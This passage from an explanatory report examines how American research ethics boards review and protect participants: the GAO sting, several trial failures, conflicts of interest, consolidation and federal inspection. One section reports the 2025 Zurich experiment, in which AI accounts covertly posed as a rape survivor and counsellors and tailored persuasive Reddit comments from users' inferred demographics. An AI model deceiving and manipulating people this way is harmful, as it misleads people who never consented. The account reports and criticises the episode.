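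Committees questioned the consent arrangements or asked for changes to them in 88% of the reviews. They often said nothing about whether the risks were worth taking, even though the main argument for having committees is that consent is not enough. Consent forms are easier to discuss than risks because any member can suggest a clearer sentence, but few can estimate how often a new drug will damage the liver.

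The members may have weighed risks and benefits silently while reading the protocol and found nothing to argue about. *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions* quotes Lidz as saying that the discussions were thoughtful and serious but "sometimes don't cover everything". But if a member silently judges a risk acceptable, the others can't explain why it isn't, and a committee's main advantage over a single reviewer is that its members can correct one another.

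A board also has to consider whether a study is scientifically sound, because no risk is reasonable in a trial that cannot answer its question. *Flying Blind* (Shum, Hey and colleagues, 2024) examined the written procedures and guidance that boards at 35 American non-profit institutions and one company give their reviewers, looking for 15 aspects of scientific merit. Nearly all mentioned study design, but only 53% mentioned reducing bias and 10% mentioned controlling for confounders, outside factors that can make a useless treatment look effective.

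The study examined instructions rather than reviews, so it doesn't show what Michael Wilkes, a professor of medicine who worked on it, told Kusterbeck: that "frequently, no one is examining the science" behind a trial. An experienced trial statistician will look for confounders whether or not a manual tells her to. Harter said his own board asked why a surgeon wanted to test a drug for shoulder pain when earlier trials had found that it made no significant difference. But he thinks that small institutions often struggle to judge the science, and that boards disagree mainly because members review protocols beyond their expertise.

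### An invented device before three boards

In most studies of boards, nobody knows what the right decision would have been. GAO, the congressional auditor, avoided this problem by inventing a study that no competent board should have approved. Its investigators, who had no medical expertise, used information from the internet to write a protocol for a fictitious device that would help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of devices that pose a significant risk. The investigators modelled it on a real product that the FDA had withdrawn from the market, according to The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*. They sent the protocol to three independent boards, along with a made-up CV and a forged medical licence.

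Two of the boards asked for so much information that the investigators gave up. One wanted the results of animal tests mentioned in the protocol, and the other wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record his incisions. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), a testimony to Congress, reports that a manager at the first board later called the protocol "awful" and a member of the second called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

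The third board's minutes described the device as "probably very safe", and its members approved the study unanimously. They had asked for only minor edits, including making the consent form readable for someone with a fifth-grade education. They never saw the animal results. They also accepted a false statement that the FDA had cleared the device, which they could have checked in a public database.

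ProPublica's *Reports show weaknesses in oversight of clinical trials* identified this board as Coast IRB, a Colorado company. Its chief executive told Congress that the sting was illegal and harmful, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Coast IRB Tells Congressional Committee Sting Operation Was Illegal and Harmful* (2009). Within weeks the FDA sent Coast a warning letter about five serious violations, and the company announced it would close, as CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation* reported.

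Coast had a partial excuse, since boards generally assume that researchers are honest, and none of the three questioned the forged licence. But the protocol contained no good evidence that the device was safe, and the other two boards noticed this. All three were independent boards, so commercial motives alone can't explain why only one approved the protocol.

The test is weak evidence of how often boards make such mistakes. Even if the boards had been chosen at random, one approval out of three would be statistically compatible with a true approval rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The investigators instead chose boards whose initial paperwork looked less burdensome.

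The investigators also set up a fake review board that had only a mailbox as its office, and advertised "Fast Approval!". HHS registered it, and a real company asked it to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery. HHS officials told GAO that they did not check whether the information in registrations was true. At the time, three employees handled about 300 registrations a month, as well as 300 applications from institutions that wanted to do federally funded research.

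### When disagreement is a mistake

Coast's approval was a mistake because a device without safety evidence is too dangerous to test on people, wherever the hospital is and whatever its board values. Many other disagreements between boards are harder to judge. Patients may get fewer headaches at a hospital whose neurologists do lumbar punctures every day than at one whose doctors rarely do them, so one board could reasonably approve a study that another refuses. Two boards that expect the same number of headaches may still disagree about how much the knowledge from the study is worth.

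Laura Stark, a historian and sociologist of medicine, observed boards' closed meetings for *Behind Closed Doors* (2012). She found that members often decide about a new protocol by comparing it with studies they have argued about before. Stark calls these earlier decisions local precedents. For example, if a participant in one hospital's survey on depression became suicidal, the board there might require every later survey to have a psychologist on call, while a board without that experience might never think of it. Local precedents help explain how a board can be fairly consistent over time and still disagree with other boards.

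Local precedents can improve a board's judgment without making its decisions correct. A board may overestimate the chance of a rare accident because it has seen one, or underestimate it because it has been lucky. Local precedents also cannot justify all the disagreement among the veterans' clinics, which belonged to one national health system and were joining the same observational study. Local conditions might justify an extra safeguard at one clinic, but hardly a change that made the study riskier.

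Boards can also learn from one another. Sara Huston, a geneticist who joined a board in Chicago, told Kusterbeck that in the 2010s some boards were too lenient about genetic data and others too protective. She thinks boards now handle such data fairly consistently, after years of sharing their experiences at conferences and by word of mouth. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that some disagreement comes from unfamiliarity with a new kind of research and fades with experience.

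Committees can agree with one another without judging risk accurately. The National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations* reports a 1969 survey of 300 biomedical committees, 34% of which had never modified or rejected a project. Those committees would have agreed with one another almost perfectly, probably because they approved whatever their colleagues proposed.

### Language models as aids to committees

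Some researchers hope that artificial intelligence can make reviews more consistent. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, call ethics approval the most human-centred stage of biomedical research, but they write that general-purpose AI is beginning to help screen proposals for ethical problems, prepare documents and check compliance. Even in their most advanced scenario, in which AI prepares the whole application and predicts what the committee will require, people verify the work and give final approval.

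A language model could help with the gaps that Lidz and colleagues found by listing the criteria that an application does not address, so that members discuss them. A printed checklist would do some of this, but members would have to search a 200-page protocol themselves to find that the monitoring plan is missing.

Judging whether the risks are reasonable is harder, and so is telling whether a model does it well. An obvious measure is how often the model agrees with a committee, but committees often disagree with each other. On Shah and colleagues' antibiotic question, a model that always gave the same answer could agree with at most 59% of the chairs, and on the allergy test with at most 43%. Agreement of 60% would therefore be excellent on one question and poor on another, so developers should compare a model's agreement rate with how often two human reviewers agree.

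High agreement could also be a bad sign. Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers adapt language models for ethics review by training them partly on institutions' own records. Such a model could help a board treat similar studies alike. It would also learn that board's precedents, and might learn to focus mostly on the consent form.

### A fair test of committees' judgement

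*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) found 198 empirical studies of ethics review, none of which was a controlled trial. Most concerned how committees are organised and how long they take. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of committees' decisions, but none defined either in a measurable way.

A better study would repeat GAO's test on a larger scale and without forged licences. Jon Newlin, who manages research protection at the Feinstein Institutes in New York, suggests in *Participant Protection Is IRB's Mission, but Difficult to Measure* (2022) that institutions could plant bogus protocols if a few insiders knew and the results were used only for improvement. Researchers could take protocols from completed trials, remove the names, and have experts insert a serious fault into half, such as a dose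 far above what the animal tests support or a lumbar puncture that serves no purpose. They would then send each protocol to several randomly chosen boards and count the faults the boards found and the sound studies they refused. With 100 boards, they could estimate how often boards approve a given faulty protocol to within about ten percentage points.

For the unaltered protocols, the boards should also estimate how many participants will suffer serious harm. The researchers already know how many did, so they could measure each board's accuracy directly. Sending some protocols back to the same boards a year later, with the details disguised, would show whether a board's decisions follow its own precedents or vary by chance. An experienced reviewer working alone with a checklist should judge the same protocols, to test whether a board's meetings help it find more faults than one person would.

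Most of the inconsistency between boards would be reasonable if they found nearly all the planted faults, predicted harm well and disagreed only about borderline studies. But if they split over a tenfold overdose, as the three boards did over GAO's device, volunteers' protection would depend largely on which board reviewed their study.

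## Whether review protects participants, and how that could be measured

A board could find every fault planted in a test protocol and still not make participants safer. Researchers might have noticed an excessive dose themselves before giving it to anyone, or they might accept the board's lower dose on paper and then ignore it. Knowing whether review protects participants requires comparing what happens to them with what would have happened without review.

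No American agency has measured how well review boards protect participants. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2023 that the FDA and the Office for Human Research Protections, which oversee the boards, had never done so, and that nobody had a validated way to do it. The health department's inspector general had called for such measures in 1998, and a presidential bioethics commission did so again in 2011. While revising the Common Rule, officials considered a central database of adverse events, which are medical harms that participants suffer during a study, whether or not the study caused them. They dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that figures from such different studies would be comparable. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to bring experts together to look for a measure, but in May 2026 GAO's website still listed it as only partly addressed.

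The lack of evidence doesn't mean that boards fail. Penn Medicine's *The Problem* points out that researchers have studied the burdens of review thoroughly and its benefits very little, partly because injuries that happen are easier to document than injuries that boards prevent. Critics can therefore make rough estimates of the lives lost to delay, but defenders have no estimate of the lives saved.

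### Why counting injuries misleads

Luke Gelinas, a senior chair at the independent board Advarra, argued against the obvious measure of protection, the number of participants who get hurt, at a federal meeting in October 2024, recorded in OHRP and FDA's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024). A participant may be injured by something that even a careful review could not have predicted, and a badly reviewed study may, by luck, hurt no one.

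Suppose a careful board reduces each participant's risk of serious injury in a 200-person trial to 1 in 1,000. There is still an 18% chance that at least one participant will be seriously hurt. If a careless board leaves the risk at 1 in 500, that chance rises to 33%, so about two times out of three nobody is seriously hurt and the careless review appears adequate.

Counting harms across many trials would reduce the effect of luck, but it wouldn't remove the differences in the kinds of research that boards review. A cancer hospital's participants will die more often than a psychology department's, whatever their boards do. *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?* (Coleman and Bouësseau, 2008) explains that comparing an institution before and after it sets up a committee doesn't solve this, because injuries might increase if researchers have started to study more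 serious illnesses, for which greater risks are justified. There is also little data to compare, because no system records how often research harms people, according to *Managing What You Can't Measure* (Rosenfeld, 2020).

Gelinas prefers to ask whether a board was justified, given the information it had, in finding that a study met the legal criteria. This is fairer to the board, but it leaves open whether the board's judgement helped anyone. He also suggested asking whether adverse events were more frequent than expected. If a protocol predicts 30 bad headaches and 90 patients get one, somebody misjudged the risk, but the figures alone don't show whether it was the board or the neurologist running the study.

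### What the proposed measures would miss

The October 2024 meeting, which the two agencies held in response to GAO, considered four ways of measuring boards' effectiveness.

One proposal was to monitor studies after approval. Penn State University's auditors start before the first participant enrols, so that researchers can correct problems with recruitment or consent. Audits can show that a nurse is using an outdated consent form, but they would miss a dangerous plan that everyone follows. SACHRP (2023), the committee that advises the health secretary on research protections, says it is also hard to tell whether the board is the reason when researchers do behave well.

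Accreditation and peer review assess the institution. The main American accrediting body sends trained reviewers to examine, among other things, how an institution trains board members and manages conflicts of interest. The University of California and Stanford created a cheaper network in which staff from other boards observe meetings and interview investigators. In a 2021 survey of 253 administrators at accredited institutions, 73% of the 103 who replied thought accreditation had strengthened the protection of participants. This is weak evidence, because most of the administrators did not reply and those who did had an interest in believing their effort had been worthwhile. SACHRP calls accreditation a "surrogate endpoint", meaning something researchers measure in place of what they care about, such as cholesterol instead of heart attacks. In Canada, a national council recommended an accreditation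 system in 2005, but the country never built one, according to Healthy Debate (2026).

Participants could also describe their experience in a survey, which might show that many felt pressured to join. But a patient whose consent interview goes badly can't easily tell whether the board approved a poor procedure or the researcher carried out a good one poorly. She also can't report the benefit of being spared a second biopsy if the board removed it before she heard of the study.

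Laura Stark, who observed boards' meetings for her book, proposed studying the quality of their deliberations, including whose expertise members take seriously and how they use their own precedents. This would come closest to measuring what a board does. It would still miss any danger that the researchers left out of the file, and nobody has shown that boards with better discussions have fewer injured participants. The meeting's moderator, the NIH bioethicist Holly Taylor, said the field does not yet know how to measure any of these things well.

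The tools that institutions already use have much the same gap. Researchers in the Consortium to Advance Effective Research Ethics Oversight (AEREO), formed in 2018 to study whether review works, analysed ten of them. Lynch and Abdirisak report in *Evaluating the Quality of Research Ethics Review and Oversight* that all ten concentrated on boards' structure and procedures, such as members' expertise and the type of review. Eight could not be used to assess what happened to participants. The other two covered adverse events, failures of informed consent and participants' experiences.

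Coleman, Khadem and colleagues (2025), in *A World Health Organization tool for assessing research ethics oversight systems*, describe the newer tool's 48 indicators as simple and easy to measure. The indicators cover a country's national arrangements, its committees and its research institutions. Such a checklist is probably most useful where oversight barely exists. Coleman and Bouësseau think almost any review helps in a country that has none, if only because researchers then have to write a protocol. The checklist will reveal less about a well-staffed American board that already has the right members and procedures.

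A poor measure can also make review worse. SACHRP compares this danger to that of schools teaching to the test, and American boards went through something similar when federal audits led universities to put a lot of work into documentation.

### Four approved studies and the safeguards that failed

AEREO's *Recommendations* include examining adverse events to find out whether anyone could have avoided them. Such examinations can't show how often ethics review works, because they start from the failures, but they can show which safeguard failed.

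The gene therapy trial in which Jesse Gelsinger died in 1999 had more reviewers than most. Besides the university's board, a public advisory committee at NIH discussed the trial in 1995, and one of the committee's reviewers thought it too dangerous for people whose disease was under control. He relented after the researchers agreed to put the virus carrying the gene into the bloodstream instead of directly into the liver. The FDA later had them change back, reasoning that the virus would end up in the liver anyway, and the advisory committee did not learn of the change.

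The clearest failures came after approval. FDA investigators found that earlier patients had suffered liver reactions serious enough to halt the trial under its own rules, and that the researchers had not reported them promptly. They also found that Gelsinger's blood ammonia was above the protocol's limit when he received the virus. The University of Pennsylvania paid about $517,000 in 2005 to settle the government's claims, without admitting wrongdoing. The protocol's stopping rule might have saved him if the researchers had followed it. A more cautious board could have written a stricter rule, but the same researchers would have had to apply it.

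In 2001, Ellen Roche volunteered for a study in which participants inhaled hexamethonium. Review before the study failed because neither the investigators nor the board found the published evidence that the drug could damage the lungs. The study could still have been stopped after the first volunteer developed a cough and shortness of breath that lasted about a week. The investigators did not report these symptoms to the board before giving the drug to two more volunteers, the second of whom was Roche. The first volunteer's cough could easily have been due to a cold, but a prompt report would have given someone outside the laboratory a reason to search the literature again.

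In 2021 the drug company Eisai was testing Leqembi, a treatment for early Alzheimer's disease, in nearly 1,800 people. People with two copies of a gene variant called APOE4 are more likely to develop Alzheimer's and to have brain swelling or bleeding from the drug. In the main trial, scans showed swelling in about 33% of people with two copies who took Leqembi, compared with 5% of those without the variant. Eisai tested the volunteers' genes, but its consent form said it would not tell them the results. The New York Times reported in October 2024 that 274 volunteers had joined without learning that they were at especially high risk. Two of them later died, and more than 100 others had brain swelling or bleeding, most of it mild.

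The secrecy was written into a consent form, which a board has to read and approve. Monitoring the study after that approval would not have exposed the problem, since the researchers were doing what the form said. There is a case for withholding the result, because it also tells a person about her own and her children's risk of Alzheimer's, and some people would rather not know. But the form could have let each volunteer choose. The FDA's warning on the approved drug now says that doctors should test patients for the variant before treatment and discuss the risk with them, so paying patients should get information that the volunteers did not.

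**The Zurich experiment, 2025.** Researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over four months, their AI accounts wrote 1,783 comments without the users' knowledge, according to The Decoder. Some accounts used false identities, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, a language model first guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts, so that a second model could tailor its argument.

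The ethics committee had noticed the main problems a year earlier. It told the researchers that the study was "exceptionally challenging" and that they should justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and fully comply with the platform's rules. But the committee's assessments are "not legally binding", a university spokesperson told 404 Media. The researchers posted undisclosed AI comments even though the forum's rules prohibited them. They also falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent, The Decoder reported.

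The forum's moderators also said that the researchers had switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without going back to the committee. The university stood by its approval but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post that the university said the researchers themselves are responsible for carrying out the project.

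The committee gave good advice but could not enforce it. An American board could have refused the study or made its advice a condition of approval, and the researchers would have needed its permission to change the arguments. But the university considered the risks minimal. An American board that agreed might have waived consent, so its binding power would have protected the forum's users only if the board had been willing to use it.

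### What the other safeguards can catch

An ethics committee works mostly from documents, before anything has happened. Other safeguards cover what it can't see, or isn't expert enough to judge.

| Safeguard | When it acts | What the others would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific review | Before the ethics committee decides, or alongside it | A design that cannot answer its question, or a known danger that only a specialist would recognise |
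| Ethics committee | Before the study, and when the plan changes | A scientifically sound study that withholds important facts or asks too much of its participants |
| Data monitoring committee | While results come in | A treatment that harms more people than the alternative does |
| Incident reports | As soon as something goes wrong | An unexpected injury that should delay the next dose |
| Inspection | During or after the study | Researchers who depart from the approved plan, or records that don't match what happened |

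Many boards are weak at scientific review. Shum and colleagues cite interviews in which some members said they ignored scientific merit and others felt unqualified to judge it. Some universities have set up separate committees to review the science. *Scientific Review Committees as part of institutional review of human participant research* (Selker, Welch and colleagues, 2020) describes early efforts at institutions with large federal research grants. A lung specialist on such a committee might have recognised the danger of hexamethonium, but she would have been less likely to object to Eisai's consent form, because keeping the genetic results secret did not make the study less scientifically sound.

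A data monitoring committee has information that nobody else has during a trial. Suppose a drug trial at 30 hospitals has 15 heart attacks, 12 among patients on the drug and three among those on the placebo. Most hospitals would see one or none, and their doctors usually don't know which treatment a patient is getting. Only someone who can see all the results, sorted by treatment, will notice that the drug may be dangerous. But most studies have no such committee, and one would help little in a trial like Roche's, where the third person to receive the drug died.

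Small early trials depend on incident reports from investigators, who may not want to believe that their drug caused a participant's symptoms. A data monitoring committee has the same weakness, because it can count only the injuries that researchers record. Inspectors can compare the records with what participants and staff remember, but they usually arrive too late to help the people in the study. They also tend to check what is easy to check. According to GAO, the most common faults in the FDA's warnings to boards between 2010 and 2021 were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. SACHRP thinks inspectors are unlikely to conclude that a board accepted an unreasonable risk.

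Researchers are present throughout a study, and Bioethics Today's *Looking Beyond the IRB* argues that the focus on boards may encourage them to leave the ethics of their work to somebody else. If so, a board could catch some mistakes but cause others by making researchers less careful. What would matter to participants is the total effect, which nobody has measured either.

### Studies that could show an effect

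Lynch, Nicholls and colleagues argue in *Of Parachutes and Participant Protection* (2019) that any evaluation of boards should start with outcomes. Their title recalls an old joke among doctors that nobody has ever tested parachutes in a randomised trial. Such a trial is unnecessary because almost everyone who jumps from a plane without a parachute dies. But most studies would hurt nobody even without review, so board members would hardly notice whether their board was preventing many injuries or none.

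*The IRB Review System* (APS Observer, 2001) proposes a direct test. For a year, a board would approve a random half of its applications without review and review the rest as usual, then count the problems in each half. In *Some reflections on evaluating institutional review board effectiveness* (2015), Resnik also suggests randomised trials, along with studies that follow participants over time. He notes that more research on boards' staffing, speed or consistency will not show whether they work unless it also collects data on participants' welfare and rights.

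The random-half experiment would be hardest to carry out in the riskiest research, where it would be most informative. Federal law does not let a board approve a new drug's first human trial without reviewing it, and few people would want it to. An experiment with interviews and surveys would be easier to defend, but serious injuries are so rare in those studies that both halves would probably have none. Even in riskier research, if review halved the risk of serious injury from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000, researchers would need about 23,500 participants in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice they would need more, because people in the same study face the same dangers and injuries would therefore tend to cluster.

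Outcomes other than injury can be studied with far fewer people. In the surveys that Tam and colleagues pooled, about two-thirds of trial participants understood the risks. If better review raised that to three-quarters, about 500 participants in each group could be enough to detect the change, again with some allowance for similarities among people in the same study. Researchers could randomly assign applications to ordinary review with or without an added specialist's report, so that every study would still be reviewed. Coleman and Bouësseau suggest other outcomes, including whether review changes people's decisions about joining and whether researchers follow the committee's guidance. They propose checking whether researchers follow the guidance by sending actors to pose as prospective participants and see how they are treated.

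None of these outcomes directly shows whether review makes research less dangerous. To assess that, a panel of experts could compare each submitted protocol with the approved version, without knowing which was which, and estimate the expected harm of both. The panel would also detect changes that made a study riskier, like those that 12 boards requested in the study of veterans' clinics. It could estimate the effect on rare injuries without waiting for them to happen, although its estimates might be wrong.

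Both the panel and the random-half experiment would miss the dangerous studies that the prospect of review deters. In the experiment, all researchers would write their applications expecting that a board might read them, so the result would show the effect of reading applications, but not the effect of knowing that review is compulsory. Measuring that effect would require researchers who knew, before planning a study, that nobody would review it. The 2017 revision of the Common Rule created something like this when it exempted more low-risk research. Universities could compare how complaints and breaches of confidentiality changed after the revision in the newly exempt kinds of study and in studies that still needed review. They would need records from both periods, and problems in exempt studies are the least likely to be on file because their researchers no longer report to a board.

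## Who pays, chooses and inspects the reviewers

Nobody can yet tell from the results which boards protect participants well, so it matters whether reviewers have good reasons to be careful. Both main kinds of American board have financial reasons to be lenient.

### The university's grants and the company's fees

When a university board reviews the rheumatologist's arthritis trial, its members judge a colleague whose grant helps fund their employer. If they refuse the trial, the university could lose that money. A standard NIH research grant averaged $664,000 a year in 2025, according to the Institute for Progress.

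A university may also have a stake in the treatment itself. James Wilson, the principal investigator when Jesse Gelsinger died in a trial, had a significant financial interest in a biotechnology company that stood to gain from the trial. The University of Pennsylvania had waived parts of its conflict-of-interest policies, granted the company exclusive licences and come to depend on it for research money. The bodies overseeing the work consisted largely of the university's own faculty.

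An independent board has no colleagues to please, but the sponsor whose trial it reviews is its customer. The fee for one review is small compared with the cost of a trial, yet a drug company that runs dozens of trials can take them all to a competing board. University researchers usually have to use their own university's board, which can refuse a study without losing a customer.

| | University board | Independent board |
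|---|---|---|
| Where its parent organisation's money comes from | Research grants, and sometimes investments in sponsors or gifts from them | Review fees, and often other services for the same sponsors |
| What a refusal could cost | The grant, and a colleague's goodwill | The sponsor's future business |
| Safeguards that some boards described to GAO | Officials who raise research funds may not sit on the board; a member from outside the university must attend every meeting | Board members may not own shares in the company; sales staff may not attend meetings; investors may not see protocols |

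Federal rules bar a board member from reviewing a study in which he has a conflicting interest, but in a 2015 survey of academic boards, 25% of the members who reported conflicts had voted on such a study. The rules do not require boards to manage the conflicts of the organisations that run them. GAO found that ten of the 11 boards it examined had procedures for this anyway, although some experts told GAO there was no good evidence that such procedures lead to more ethical decisions.

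It is hard to say whether university or commercial review boards have the worse conflict of interest. A university has more money at stake in a single study, and its board members may have to work with researchers whose studies they reject. But a university can send a study in which it has an unusual stake to an outside board, whereas a company that depends on review fees has the same conflict in every study it accepts.

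### How two companies came to dominate commercial review

The first independent board opened in 1968. Demand grew after 1981, when the FDA began to require review of drug trials conducted outside institutions, for example by doctors in private practice. Drug companies then paid for a growing share of trials, and they wanted quick answers. Two independent boards told GAO that they took about three weeks to approve a study, while two boards at research institutions took about 18 weeks.

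Independent boards make up only 2% of American boards, but their share of research on investigational drugs rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, when they overtook university boards for the first time. The pandemic may have exaggerated the last part of this rise, because it stopped much of the research at universities and hospitals, but the share had been growing for years before that.

Private equity firms, which usually buy companies to expand them and sell them at a profit, were merging the independent boards. WCG began in 2012 as a merger of two boards and then bought four more. Advarra began in 2017 as a merger of two others, which had already absorbed six, and has since bought another three. By 2021 the two companies reviewed about 92% of the drug research that went to independent boards, or about 44% of all drug research reviewed.

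Some people GAO interviewed thought the investors had improved staff training and given boards more resources. Most of the experts worried that pressure for speed and profit would make reviewers less attentive to harm. The mergers could also make boards more willing to make decisions that sponsors dislike, since sponsors have fewer other boards to turn to. But each company still has one large rival that would take the business. And if either company's reviewers consistently overlook a problem, that now affects a large part of American drug research.

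### Novo Nordisk's trials at WCG

In May 2024 the Danish company Novo Nordisk needed a board to review an American trial of semaglutide, the active ingredient in Ozempic, as a treatment for liver disease. It hired WCG, which its parent company, Novo Holdings, partly owned, according to The New York Times' *How private equity oversees the ethics of drug research* (October 2025). Novo Holdings had invested in WCG in late 2019, and two of its officials took seats on WCG's board of directors.

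WCG reviewed 17 Novo trials between 2012 and the investment. In the six years after it, WCG reviewed at least 46, roughly three times as many per year. The investment may not explain all of this increase, because Novo was testing semaglutide for many new uses in those years and the mergers had left it with fewer other boards to hire. The reviews are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the ownership influenced any of them.

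WCG declined to be interviewed and said its policy forbade comment on clients or their trials. In a 2021 filing with the American securities regulator, it denied having a conflict, saying it kept its commercial interests separate from its ethics reviews. But it warned in the same filing that regulators might claim that selling several services to one client "compromises the integrity of the IRB decisions". Novo said it expects all its partners to meet strict regulatory and ethical standards.

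Those other services probably matter more than the shareholding, because they affect many more sponsors. WCG has bought 31 companies that do work such as planning trials and recruiting volunteers, and it now earns more from helping drug companies run trials than from reviewing them. A sponsor angry about a refusal could therefore withdraw business worth much more than the review fee.

Advarra has a similar connection through Blackstone, the world's largest private equity firm, which bought a majority stake in it with another fund in 2022. Blackstone also owns Clarus, which finances trials of experimental drugs, and The New York Times found that Advarra had reviewed trials of at least ten drugs in Clarus's portfolio. Blackstone said that it does not make operational decisions for the drug companies, and Advarra said that Blackstone "has never attempted to influence the review of a clinical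 trial".

John Ennever, a former vice president at the company that became WCG, said that its new private equity owners laid off 30% of the workforce in 2012 and replaced outside members of the review panels with employees. The owners declined to comment. If he is right, some of the people judging customers' trials depended on the company for their salaries, unlike a university professor serving on a panel.

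Four former Advarra employees described pressure to process consent forms faster, and three said they had quotas. One said employees got a warning for falling short and could get a bonus for exceeding a certain number. Advarra denied setting quotas or paying bonuses for volume or speed, and said it recommends changes to the vast majority of protocols. Those recommendations are weak evidence of rigour, since boards mostly ask for changes to the wording of consent forms. Advarra had also approved the Leqembi trial, though it pointed out that ethics committees in other countries had done so too.

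### Letting researchers choose their board

The Institute for Progress sees commercial boards' independence from universities as a strength, and wants to make these boards available to everyone. Under its plan, a federally funded researcher could choose any qualified outside board, and her university would have to accept the choice. The cost of review would appear in her grant budget. Universities now pay for their boards out of general overheads, so a university's own board looks free and an outside one expensive, even though independent boards charge commercial sponsors about as much as universities do.

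The person who chooses the board is not one of the people it protects. Suppose the rheumatologist can choose between two accredited boards that charge the same and both answer within three weeks, but only one tends to demand an extra safety test before a trial like hers. She believes her drug is safe, so she will probably choose the other board, and her patients will never know she had a choice. Researchers can easily compare boards' speed and price, but even a researcher who wanted the most careful board would have trouble finding it. Competition would therefore probably make boards faster without making them more careful, and it could make them more lenient.

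The Institute for Progress replies that low standards are bad for business, because a board that fails federal audits could lose its ability to operate. It also argues that a board that reviews hundreds of similar trials learns to recognise their common faults, while a university board may see one such trial a year. Sponsors also have reason to want a careful review, since a death can end a drug's development. A lenient board can go out of business, as Coast IRB did in 2009, although GAO's undercover test, rather than Coast's customers, exposed its leniency.

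The FDA's inspections give a slight reason for caution about independent boards. Between 2010 and 2021, 7% of its inspections of these boards ended in the most serious category of finding, compared with 4% of its inspections overall. These findings mostly concern paperwork, though, and do not show that independent boards approve more dangerous trials.

Letting researchers choose their board would be safer if they had to tell a second board that the first had refused their study. A more radical alternative is to assign studies to accredited boards at random and pay the boards from a common fund. Sponsors could then neither reward a lenient board nor punish a strict one, although boards would lose some of the expertise that comes from specialising.

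### Stronger federal standards

The philanthropy Arnold Ventures proposes nearly the opposite remedy in *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight* (July 2026). It argues that federal inspections are mostly box-checking, so a board could pass one while approving studies that put patients at unreasonable risk. It wants HHS to write performance standards with specific criteria for weighing harms against benefits. It also wants Congress to make boards assess whether a trial is scientifically valid and to give federal regulators more money for overseeing boards.

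Before approving a new study, boards would also have to consider data from similar studies that had failed. This is the most practical of the proposals, because an inspector could check whether boards had done it, and it would help them spot dangers like the one Johns Hopkins missed when it let volunteers inhale hexamethonium.

General performance standards are harder to write, and universities might respond to them by adding paperwork, as they did after the suspensions of the late 1990s. Arnold Ventures asks the FDA to convene experts to find ways to assess boards' performance, but the standards will be difficult to enforce until there is a way to do so.

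The two plans have different aims, but they overlap. The Institute for Progress also wants more random inspections, especially of the few independent boards that review a large share of trials, and both organisations see a use for accreditation. They disagree mainly about whether boards need more competition or more supervision. Researchers who wait months for approval of a harmless study have good reason to want competition. For the first human trial of a drug, supervision seems more important, because going elsewhere would not help a volunteer who has already been injured.

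### One board for many hospitals

Under single-board review, one board decides for every hospital in a trial, and the other hospitals sign agreements to rely on its decision. They remain responsible for how their own staff carry out the study. Since 2018, the NIH has expected single-board review for the multi-site studies it funds, and the Common Rule's requirement took effect in 2020. Independent boards have benefited from the change because they have the staff and experience to deal with many hospitals at once.

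The main advantage is speed, as in the INVESTED vaccine trial, where approval took 81 days on average instead of 121.

The disadvantage of using a single board is the loss of independent second opinions. Suppose any one board has a 10% chance of noticing a hidden danger in a protocol. If 30 boards review the protocol independently, there is a 96% chance that at least one will notice it.

In practice, the other 29 boards add much less than this. They all read the same protocol and the same summary of earlier evidence, so they may all miss a danger for the same reason (correlated failure). A board that objects may protect only its own hospital's patients. The one board that rejected the veterans' clinics study could not stop it at the other clinics. Extra boards can also make a study worse, as the two that insisted on riskier procedures did. The extra reviews would be more valuable if boards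 shared their objections before any hospital enrolled a patient.

Single-board review also puts more distance between the reviewers and the research. Four of the five institution-based boards in GAO's sample made routine visits to studies at their own institutions, or had colleagues do so. None of them made routine visits when acting as the single board for another institution. Two said they expected the local compliance staff to monitor the study and report problems.

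Nobody knows whether these gains outweigh the losses. Defino (2025) reports in *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* that Molly Klote, a former director of the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), said no one had collected data on whether the single-board requirement works. In her previous job at the Department of Veterans Affairs, she had found the requirement "incredibly difficult" to follow. The department could not send data to some university boards because their computer systems did not meet federal security rules, and it had to grant several waivers.

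### Who inspects the boards

Two federal agencies inspect the country's roughly 2,300 boards. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, covering about 13% of the organisations under its authority. At that rate, an organisation could expect a visit about every eight years. FDA guidance calls for one at least every five years, but officials told GAO that they do not track whether they meet this target. Inspections are also fairly brief and cover at most three research protocols.

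OHRP inspects more thoroughly but much less often. A team of eight to ten people reads the files of 30 to 50 studies and watches the board meet. The office aims for three or four routine inspections a year, but completed only 29 in the same 12 years. At that rate, it would take nearly 700 years to inspect each of the roughly 1,640 organisations it oversees.

With so few visits, it makes sense to inspect the busiest boards first, and both agencies try to do this. But they rely on each board to report how many studies it reviews, and some of these reports are badly wrong. One organisation with eight boards reported the combined total for each board, so it appeared to review eight times as many studies as it did.

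Until recently, OHRP did not routinely inspect independent boards because it thought its authority over them was unclear. The revised Common Rule settled the matter in 2018, and OHRP completed its first routine inspection of an independent board in 2022, finding violations. Overall, OHRP found violations by the board in 52% of its routine inspections. The FDA's low rate of serious findings is therefore not very reassuring, though the two agencies classify problems differently and visit different institutions.

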